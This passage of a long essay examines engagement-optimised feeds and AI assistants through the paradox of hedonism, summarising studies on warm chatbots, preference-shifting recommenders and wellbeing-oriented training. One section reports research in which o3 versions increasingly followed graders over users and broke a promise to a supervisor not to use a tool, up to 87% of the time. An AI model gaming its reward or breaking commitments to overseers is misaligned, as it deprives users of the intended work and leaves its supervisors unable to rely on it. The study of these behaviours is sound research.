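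They used a steering vector to control how friendly the AI was. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The settings ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (extremely keen on a relationship). In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting and either emotional topics or British politics to discuss. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

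The table compares people who had the warm versions (doses above 0) with people who had the cold ones (below 0). The differences are in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
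| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

How much people liked the AI, how attached they became, and how much they wanted AI companionship in future all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people recoil when an AI gushes or claims to have lived a human life. A pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found something similar with chatbots that encouraged people to exercise. Participants found a chatbot without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying than one that expressed empathy in every reply.

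Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. It rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, not far below the most appealing dose. If developers are following users' approval, the trend should level off near 0.5, which is also where people became most attached.

Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The rest of the narrowing in the gap between warm and cold versions came from people gradually coming to like the cold versions more. This still matters for developers, because a test based on first impressions would have overestimated the advantage of the warm versions by nearly a factor of three.

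Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as wanting diverging from liking, as it can in addiction. The evidence for wanting is less convincing, because it relies mainly on how sad people felt when conversations ended. That sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sad to say goodbye to something without craving it. The researchers point out that attachment also grows in healthy relationships after the initial excitement fades, but they were more worried here because people felt less connected to the AI as their attachment grew.

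They also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers consider a sign of developing dependency. But wanting rose for 68% and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would fit this pattern by chance. The random assignment provides better evidence. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who also had emotional conversations instead of political ones.

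None of this measurably changed wellbeing. The warm versions had almost exactly the same effect as the cold ones on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations either way. They had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection either.

People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed their feelings every day were about as well off, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker, but it suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm.

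The models in these trials are no longer current. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer assistants remember much more about their users, which Ibrahim and colleagues think could make people feel understood even without sycophancy. But giving the AI access to earlier conversations had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

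### Advice, loneliness and heavy use

Other trials also tend to find no benefit rather than clear harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, some about their health, career or relationships and others about their hobbies. Of those who got personal advice, 75% later reported following it, but after two to three weeks they were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, so it may have been sensible but not very consequential. Two to three weeks is also a short time to judge advice about changing career.

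A loneliness researcher described a similar result for companionship in Fortune (2026). First-year university students who texted every day with a chatbot that acted like an "ideal friend" did not become less lonely, but those who texted with a randomly chosen peer did. Something other than the quality of the messages probably matters, which fits the special-goods account. But the difference could also arise because a fellow student can introduce you to people or come to lunch.

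In a larger trial, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak to it, and varied the topics at random too. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

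The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

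A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), suggests that such experiments may underestimate the benefits for people who want this kind of support. Before the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both. The paper concludes that emotional support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but that it changed people's preferences even when they hadn't. If so, a product could lead some people to want it even though it doesn't help them.

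Surveys of companion apps also can't easily separate cause from effect. In August 2026, Yutong Zhang and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of people who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Those who used it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially if they used it heavily and had little support from other people. But people with fewer friends were also more likely to use it for companionship. The study identifies a group to worry about, but it can't establish that the app made them unhappy.

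### Assistants that do help

Some results are much more favourable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of daily conversations, people felt less lonely after each one. This may be consistent with the students' results, because something can relieve loneliness every evening without making it less frequent. Denton and colleagues also cite research in which companions improved longer-term wellbeing and reduced loneliness for people who already had a moderate number of friends.

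The strongest favourable evidence comes from a chatbot designed for treatment. In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got access to the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, self-reported symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, much more than in the waiting list group. Some of the difference may be due to attention alone, since the waiting list group got none.

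Therabot's users also liked it, rating their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. Its developers had trained it on conversations that experts wrote to reflect good therapy, so users seem to have enjoyed a chatbot that nobody had optimised for their approval.

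## Where the comparison fails, and where it holds literally

Therabot's users liked a chatbot that nobody had trained to be liked. This is only a bit like Mill's view that people find happiness by aiming at something else, because only the developers were aiming at something other than their users' approval. The users with depression were presumably trying to feel better, and many of them did. The table compares a feed or assistant with a guest who keeps checking whether a party is fun.

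| | The party guest | A feed or assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the aim | The guest | The company |
| What they aim at | The guest's own pleasure | Revenue, or users' satisfaction |
| What they check | Whether the guest is having fun | Clicks, watch time or thumbs-ups |
| Who or what pursues the aim | The guest | Software |
| Who loses out | The guest | Mainly the user |
| Who might notice | The guest, during the party | The user, sometimes months later |

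The most important difference is who loses out. A company that wants revenue and gets it has achieved its aim, even if its users sleep badly as a result. If the company really wants satisfied users, it can defeat its own aim, but it then resembles a host who keeps asking whether everyone is having a good time, rather than a person pursuing their own pleasure.

The paradox also differs in kind from most criticism of feeds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an objection to the rationality of pursuing pleasure, not to its morality. Someone who falls into it has foolishly harmed themselves, whereas critics of feeds mostly accuse companies of wronging other people, as New Mexico did when it sued Meta.

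A paradox should also be surprising. The paradox of hedonism is surprising because people who aim at something are usually more likely to get it. Musicians don't usually sound worse because they tried to make beautiful music, for example. But it isn't surprising that a company that maximises watch time gets more watch time. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a closer match because the company was trying fairly directly to please people, though nobody has shown that the update left them less pleased.

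### Applying the four explanations to software

The philosophers and psychologists who explained the paradox were writing about people, so applying their explanations to software takes some extrapolation.

The incompetence account transfers most easily, because companies also misjudge what will please people, though their errors differ from an individual's. Someone choosing a career gets only a few attempts, while a large feed makes an enormous number of predictions every day and can check each one against what the user did. This can make it very good at predicting clicks. Most of the remaining error comes from treating a click as a sign of satisfaction, and collecting more clicks won't correct that.

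Incompetence can also explain boredom. The Encyclopedia says that someone who repeats one pleasure until it goes stale is pursuing pleasure incompetently, since they could have alternated it with others. By that standard, the very accurate recommender that bores people in Samsun Knight's model is incompetent, and a better one would add variety. Dietz points out that if incompetence causes the paradox, an ideal agent wouldn't face it. Similarly, the problem should shrink as feeds get better at identifying what satisfies people.

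The special-goods account applies only in part. Stocker was writing about people who want only their own pleasure, and Dietz argues that those who want *other* people's pleasure should have less trouble making friends, or none. A company isn't looking for friendship, so any loss falls on users who wanted honest praise or real companionship and got something designed to please them. Someone who wanted a dance video or a working spreadsheet loses nothing in this way.

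The argument Dietz develops from Butler applies strictly only to a user who wants nothing except to be pleased, and hardly anyone does. But he also suggests that the pleasure people get from having something probably depends on how strongly they want it. If so, a feed that gradually wore down its users' interests would leave them with less desire for it to satisfy, as Cross fears streaming services do.

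The attention account doesn't transfer if users don't notice the optimisation. A recommender can estimate the probability of a like for each of a thousand posts without making anyone think about their own enjoyment. Someone who scrolls absent-mindedly for an hour is paying little attention to whether they are having fun.

### Changing what users want

A feed can also raise its score by changing what its users want, which has no real equivalent in the guest's case.

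Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user has a set of preferences, *u*, and values an item, *x*, at *u · x*. Users usually pick items they value highly from those on offer. Their preferences then drift towards ones that the items they expect to see would easily satisfy, although they also tend to keep their current tastes. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

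The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with one that they trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. They scored the items that users chose in two main ways:

engagement = Σ (preferences at the time · item chosen)

fit with original preferences = Σ (preferences at the start · item chosen)

The long-run recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one (7.49 against 5.71), but it fit users' original preferences much worse (−0.08 against 1.99). It got users to value things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. It also did worse when the researchers judged the items by the preferences users would have developed from seeing random items (−1.09 against 2.01). The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

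Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-run recommender to do well on all three scores at once. Its engagement was lower, at 5.28, but its fit with users' original preferences rose to 6.21.

This is almost the reverse of the paradox of hedonism. The guest tries to get more pleasure and gets less, while the long-run recommender makes its users easier to satisfy and then satisfies them. People sometimes do this to themselves. In the fable behind the title of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A hedonist who learned to love cheap and plentiful things would probably have a more pleasant life, so changing one's wants can be a good way to pursue pleasure.

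It seems much worse when a company changes someone else's wants to suit itself. Neither the users' later satisfaction nor their original preferences can settle whether they are better off. Someone who discovers opera at forty may be delighted, even though their tastes have changed a lot. Carroll and colleagues accept that tastes change naturally and don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed.

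The simulation shows that a recommender can raise engagement in this way, but not that real ones do. The researchers deliberately set it up so that manipulating preferences would increase engagement, and they noted that nobody had measured how often this happens in practice.

### Models that work for the grader

Training an assistant can also go wrong in a way that the classical paradox doesn't cover. During reinforcement learning, a program often grades the model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and their users want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

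Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is following graders or users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might learn that graders reward double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other would learn the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

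The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two of those three against each other. The trend towards the grader was clear on some tasks but mixed on others.

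Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
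|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped it.

In one respect, a model like this resembles the hedonist more closely than the company does. People normally enjoy a game because they want to win it, but the hedonist aims at the enjoyment instead. Similarly, developers reward a model for writing good code, and the model may end up aiming at the reward. But the hedonist gets less pleasure as a result, whereas the model can get as much reward as before, or more, and only the developers and users are worse off.

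These experiments used coding tasks, so they don't show what happens in conversations about marriages or novels. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary between settings. In an assistant that learns from users' approval, the grader is partly a prediction of what users will like, so following it would often look like ordinary sycophancy. Grader-following would be easier to spot if the reward model gave high scores to something users didn't like, such as long answers.

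The researchers also cite evidence from newer models. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

### When users check their own enjoyment

The attention account does apply when a product asks its users to check how they feel. A streaming service might ask people to rate an episode as soon as it ends, and a mood tracker might ask them about their mood twice a day. Such questions might undermine people's satisfaction in a way that silently recording their clicks can't.

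Users who answer a rating prompt are doing much the same thing as the people who moved a slider to report their happiness during *The Rite of Spring*. Those people reported smaller gains in happiness than people who only listened. In 2001, the marketing researchers Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson found that customers who expected to evaluate a service later judged it less favourably and were less willing to buy it. In both studies, people may have judged the experience more critically rather than enjoyed it less. Neither study tested a prompt in a feed or an assistant.

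There is more evidence about counting what one does. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments that Jordan Etkin published in 2016. In one, 105 students coloured shapes for ten minutes. Those who heard a running count of their finished shapes completed more, but coloured less creatively and enjoyed it less.

In another experiment, Etkin asked 95 students to record their thoughts about a day's walking. She offered some of them a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The others wore one with its display taped shut, believing they were testing its comfort. Those who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed it less. In a version with 100 people, some could choose whether to check their steps, and 71% of them checked regularly. People who could see their steps were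 also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

Two of Etkin's reading experiments help explain why. Among 310 people who read for eight minutes, seeing a page count made reading less enjoyable, except for those who had first been encouraged to think of it as useful and educational. In the other experiment, some of the 236 participants had to remember an eight-digit number while they read. Those participants read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Etkin thinks counting draws attention to output and makes a pleasure feel like work. Schooler and colleagues similarly suggest that people enjoy an activity less once they treat it as a means to an end.

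Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid people to do brief, rather dull tasks. That is a reasonable worry, since few students colour in shapes for fun. Flora and Brown also object that enjoyment often varied more within groups than between them, sometimes by more than a factor of two. This objection is weaker, because a small average difference can still matter.

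Flora and Brown surveyed 34 keen cyclists, of whom 32 used a bike computer, and found that on average they thought it made cycling more enjoyable. But anyone whose rides were spoiled by a bike computer would probably have taken it off.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people learn from the numbers. Jin, Halvari and colleagues, in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, gave 226 American adults seven minutes of maths problems and showed some of them a running count of their attempts and correct answers. Women who saw the count enjoyed the task more than women who didn't (5.06 against 4.17 on a seven-point scale). Men who saw it enjoyed the task slightly less (4.29 against 4.84), though this difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

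The researchers think the women were pleased to see evidence that they could do it because they had underestimated themselves. In an experiment with word puzzles, the count again increased women's enjoyment, unless the researchers had first told them they had beaten 90% of participants in a practice round. This looks a lot like the disappointment explanation of the paradox, because whether a number pleases or disappoints people can depend on how well they expected to do.

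Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Self‐quantification and consumer well‐being*, combined 88 studies of self-tracking covering 42,102 participants. They found a small positive correlation (0.15) between self-tracking and wellbeing, but the results varied a lot between studies. Many of the studies were surveys, so people who already felt well may have been more likely to track themselves. A fitness tracker could also make someone healthier while making their walks less fun.

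### Mood trackers and like counts

Mood trackers fit the paradox more literally than pedometers do, because they get people to monitor their feelings. *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018) tested whether mood trackers backfire. For three weeks, some participants used MoodEnhance, an app whose stated goal was to make them happier and which showed them how positive their entries had been. Others used MoodRevelation, a similar app whose stated goal was self-knowledge and which told them that negative emotions were fine. A third group only answered surveys before and after.

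Wellbeing didn't differ significantly between the three groups, which totalled 79 people. The paradox predicts that MoodEnhance's users would end up less happy, but groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a modest effect. MoodEnhance's users felt less successful at achieving their app's goal (2.29 out of 5, against 3.68 for MoodRevelation's users), wrote shorter entries and were less interested in using the app in daily life. A company that promised happiness and measured it might therefore lose customers without making anyone less happy.

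Hollis found something similar in an experiment with 139 students, who took a difficult test while wearing a watch that seemed to buzz when they were stressed. Describing the watch as a way to reduce stress didn't make them more anxious than describing it as a way to learn about themselves. But one student hated the buzz and took it as a "reminder you are sucking at this test".

Like counts are a less literal case, because they show people how others responded rather than how much they themselves enjoyed posting. Still, someone who uploads a photo of their dinner and checks the count every few minutes may enjoy the dinner less. McDonald points out that likes also do some good, since without them people who post online can feel that no one is listening. Instagram tried hiding like counts, and in 2021 it let users choose whether to see them, saying that hiding them had benefited some users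 and annoyed others.

### Three tests that would separate the views

The main views about engagement optimisation predict different results from changing one feature at a time. Here "harm" means that the optimisation leaves users less satisfied or worse off.

| Test | Satisfaction can't be aimed at directly | The wrong thing is measured | The company gets what it wants | Users get what they want |
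|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the aim from users | Less harm | Same harm | Same harm, or more | Little harm either way |
| Replace the company with a benevolent optimiser | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm mostly disappears | Little changes |
| Replace the proxy with a perfect measure | Some harm remains | Harm disappears | Harm remains unless satisfaction pays | Little changes |

The easiest test would be to hide the aim. Researchers could give everyone the same feed or assistant and tell only half of them what its developers had optimised it for. Etkin's taped-up pedometers are a good model, since nearly everyone in both groups wore a pedometer but only some could see their steps. If trying to please people fails because they notice, the people who weren't told should be more satisfied. If the company is exploiting its users, hiding the aim shouldn't help them, and could hurt them by making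 them less careful.

The people in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter presumably couldn't tell which tweets the algorithm had chosen, but they still wanted its political tweets less. So noticing the aim can't explain that result, though it might explain why people distrust praise from an assistant.

The test with a benevolent optimiser works only if a charity that took over a feed could choose its own ranking formula using the company's data. If it kept the company's formula, users would see the same posts whichever view is right. Given that freedom, those who blame the company's interests would expect the charity to do much better, while those who blame the measure would expect it to struggle, as the well-meaning platform does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because clicks don't reveal enough about what people want.

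Stray and colleagues had no advertising to sell, and their feeds left people slightly less satisfied. But they were mostly trying to reduce political hostility, so their experiment was at best a partial test.

Nobody can build a perfect measure of user satisfaction, but imagining one helps separate two explanations of the problem. Suppose a company could measure how satisfied its users would be over the next ten years, judged by preferences that nobody had manipulated. Manipulated preferences have to be excluded because a recommender like Carroll and colleagues' could otherwise score perfectly by changing what people want. People who think companies measure the wrong thing would expect this measure to solve the problem. Those who blame the company's interests would expect the company to ignore the measure whenever satisfying users cost it money.

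The view that satisfaction can't be aimed at directly also predicts that an optimiser with a perfect measure of satisfaction would give Nadia an honest opinion of her novel, because flattery would leave her less satisfied in the end. It would behave much like an assistant that wasn't trying to please her, just as Sidgwick's sensible pleasure-seeker forgets about pleasure for a while when absorbed in a game. Nadia could then trust its praise, but it still couldn't give her the pleasure of knowing that her friend had stayed up reading because he wanted to.

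## What each view implies for design: aim elsewhere, measure better or change the incentives

Sidgwick advised pleasure-seekers to put pleasure out of mind for a while and come back to it later. Philosophers after him described more exactly how an aim can guide someone who isn't thinking about it, and designers of feeds and assistants could use their accounts.

### Aims in the background

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton imagines a tennis player whose obsession with winning stops him from playing his best. A professional advises him to think less about his performance and more about the game. He gradually comes to care about the play itself, enjoys it more and plays better. He still wants to win, and he would have given up the new approach if his tennis hadn't improved.

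Railton distinguishes two kinds of hedonism. *Subjective* hedonism is the view that you should, whenever possible, work out which act is likely to make you happiest and do it. *Objective* hedonism is the view that you should do whatever will in fact make you happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. A sophisticated hedonist aims for the happiest life available but isn't committed to subjective hedonism. They do many things for their own sake or for other people's, but wouldn't live this way if it were incompatible with the happiest life.

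Railton argues that someone who would leave a friendship if it stopped making them happy can still be a real friend. He says that denying this confuses how a commitment works with how strong it is. A man can care about his wife and his child each for their own sake, although at most one of them can come first if their interests conflict. But Railton thinks a sensible hedonist won't keep checking whether a friendship makes them happy, because people don't constantly reassess the commitments that bring deep satisfaction. He also admits that the happiest people may be those who would reject even sophisticated hedonism.

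If believing in hedonism makes people less happy, hedonists would have a reason to stop believing in it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe something else. He denies that this makes the theory self-defeating, since a theory can be true without anyone believing it. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes his similar defence of moral theories that are indirectly self-defeating.

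One of Parfit's thought experiments shows the risk of losing sight of the original aim. You share a desert island with a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make you work for him. You escape by making yourself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. He can see that you believe this, so he stops making them. One day he forgets about your belief and threatens to blow up the island unless you hand over a coconut. You ignore him and you both die, because the belief, though worth acquiring, kept you from seeing when to drop it.

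### Satisfaction as a check

A company could imitate the sophisticated hedonist, though neither philosopher was writing about software. It would optimise an assistant for code that runs, facts that are right, or users achieving their stated goals. It would also occasionally ask some users whether they were satisfied, and change course if they weren't. If it ignored satisfaction entirely, it might never discover that its correct answers were unreadable.

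Railton mentions in a footnote that the paradox of hedonism might have a social form, in which a society whose only goal was happiness would be less happy than one with a wider range of goals. A company's position is closer to this case than to the party guest's, because in both, whoever sets the goal is trying to make other people happy.

The check has to be fairly loose. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, who wants above all to write good books. She sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less hard, but only a much weaker desire to write well would reliably stop her, and then her work would bore her, so she is better off accepting some bad weeks. Similarly, an assistant that points out flaws in business plans will annoy some users. If its developers corrected it whenever it annoyed someone, they would be training on approval again.

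A check also loses its value if developers start optimising for it. OpenAI trained the April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-ups, so users' approval in the A/B test was poor evidence that the update was good. The expert testers' doubts were better evidence, because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to please them.

Repeated selection can make a check unreliable even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a survey score depends equally on how useful a version of an assistant is and how charming it is, and that these vary independently. If a team rejects only the lowest-scoring quarter of versions, the rest will be about 0.3 standard deviations more charming than usual on average. If it tries 100 versions and releases the one with the highest score, it can expect that version to be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in both charm and usefulness. The team gains if the charm is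 harmless, but if the charm is flattery, the survey won't reveal it.

### When long-term value means coming back

People who think companies measure the wrong thing would rather fix the measure than keep it in the background. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and elsewhere, reviewed how this might work for feeds. They listed feedback that doesn't come from behaviour, and optimisation for long-term outcomes, among the field's open problems. They also pointed out that controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, while users may not notice large effects from controls that work. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore keep ineffective controls and remove effective ones.

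Many companies now say they optimise for long-term value, but this can just mean getting people to return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) describes how researchers did this at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. A return visit is hard to train on because it happens later and may have little to do with any one recommendation. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts whether people will come back.

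The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. They tried to predict from the next day's activity who would become a regular, defined as someone who used it on at least three days in each of the two weeks that followed. About 4% did. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, the researchers' model correctly identified the regular roughly 65% to 70% of the time.

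People who saved images or opened one related image after another were more likely to return to Pinterest. Wang and colleagues call the second pattern a "rabbit hole", the phrase the European Commission uses to criticise TikTok. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to return, once the researchers accounted for how many images they had seen. The researchers then added predictions of the useful signals to Pinterest's ranking formula, with a penalty for images that people open and abandon almost immediately.

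In a month-long test, the penalty increased total time spent by 0.35% and sessions with at least one action, such as a save or a click, by 0.16%. An earlier version, which treated anything under a second as abandonment, had made less active users less likely to return. The researchers fixed this by lowering the cut-off to half a second for these users.

Some of this probably helps people. Someone who saves a recipe has presumably found something they want, and users hid and reported fewer images with the penalty in place. But Wang and colleagues judged success by sessions, time spent, active users and actions such as saves. By these standards, someone who browses wedding dresses until two in the morning and returns the next night is a success, even if they regret staying up. Denton and colleagues think such measures are typical, and that recommender systems mostly treat retention as a sign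 of long-term satisfaction.

Retention is still a better target than clicks. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stop visiting a feed that would leave them worse off, so a company that targets retention has to avoid the worst feeds. But people keep visiting a feed that benefits them only slightly, so retention gives the company little reason to offer the best one.

### A recommender with a brake

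Another approach is to reward a recommender when users disengage. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender with two modules. The engagement module gained a point when a user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user rejected it. The braking module gained a point when a user avoided content and lost one when a session went on too long.

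The simulated users chose between healthy activities, social media and waiting. They judged each option by combining a habitual estimate of its value with one based on planning ahead:

value = β × planned estimate + (1 − β) × habitual estimate

When the recommender maximised only engagement, most users who found nearly all the content addictive became hooked, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Adding the brake reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into a mix of social media and healthier activities.

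This shows that the design can work if users behave as the researchers assumed. But Livella and colleagues decided in advance which states were healthy, whereas a real platform would have to find out, so the measurement problem remains. They also worried that a recommender isn't sustainable if people abandon it. That matters to the company, but someone who gives up an app they find addictive may be better off.

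### Two proposals for assistants

Researchers published two proposals in 2026 for training assistants to serve people's longer-term interests. In August, Anderson and colleagues called on every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result immediately.

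In this mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably busy is harmless, but after several weeks of such reassurance they may have put off looking honestly at the situation. A system that rates each reply separately would never detect the problem.

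The easiest alternative is to score replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A harder one is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The most demanding is to wait, ask people whether they regret what they did, and train the assistant towards the kinds of conversation that people regret less. The two easier methods bring back the proxy problem, since an assistant could learn to sound like a good therapist without helping anyone.

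Anderson and colleagues suggest using the delayed questions for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. This order makes sense because delayed answers are much better for judging a whole update than for judging a single reply. Suppose 20% of people regret following an assistant's advice, and an update reduces this to 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a developer would need about 25,000 answers for each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but it still wouldn't know which replies caused the improvement.

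They concede that follow-up answers may be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could become intrusive. They also accept that letting people opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because how a company names and presents the modes can steer people's choices.

The people who need this mode most may also not want it, just as over half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic AI. But someone might choose the coach when calm and be glad of it a few days later, after a row with their sister.

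In November, Denton and colleagues at Google made a broader proposal, that developers consider long-term effects throughout training and evaluation instead of building a separate mode. These include effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. They also want developers to consider harms to society, such as people's ideas becoming more alike.

For example, in a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. Asking doctors later whether they regret using AI might miss this, because a doctor who is pleased to have saved time may not notice their judgement getting worse.

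The difficulties are correspondingly larger. Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale. Researchers can't easily trace an outcome to the model's behaviour because so much else happens in people's lives, and the evidence usually arrives too late to affect its training. People and cultures also disagree about what wellbeing is, so developers would have to say whose welfare they aim to improve, over what period and according to which values. Building their answers into the default assistant would raise a stronger worry about paternalism than offering a mode that people choose.

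### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how they want their assistants to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI to benefiting users rather than pursuing revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of this commitment depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to make clear that ChatGPT should respect people's real-world relationships, and added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for future models.

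In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who cares about them, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard favours the reflective self, so the objections to assuming that it is always right apply here too.

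A written rule may achieve little if training rewards breaking it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, found significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do. It points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

OpenAI has since published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a seven-point scale, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o may have come from changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained that model.

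These scores are weak evidence about flattery, because there are fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't account for how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice. The conversations are also too short to detect dependence that builds up over weeks.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI found that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from reviews by clinicians. They measure what ChatGPT wrote rather than how its users fared afterwards.

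### Which remedy fails on which view

Companies could also change how they earn money, for example by replacing adverts with subscriptions. Courts and regulators can make harmful designs more expensive. Whether any of these remedies works depends on what caused the problem.

| If this view is right | Aim at the task and use satisfaction as a check | Find a better measure | Change the incentives |
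|---|---|---|---|
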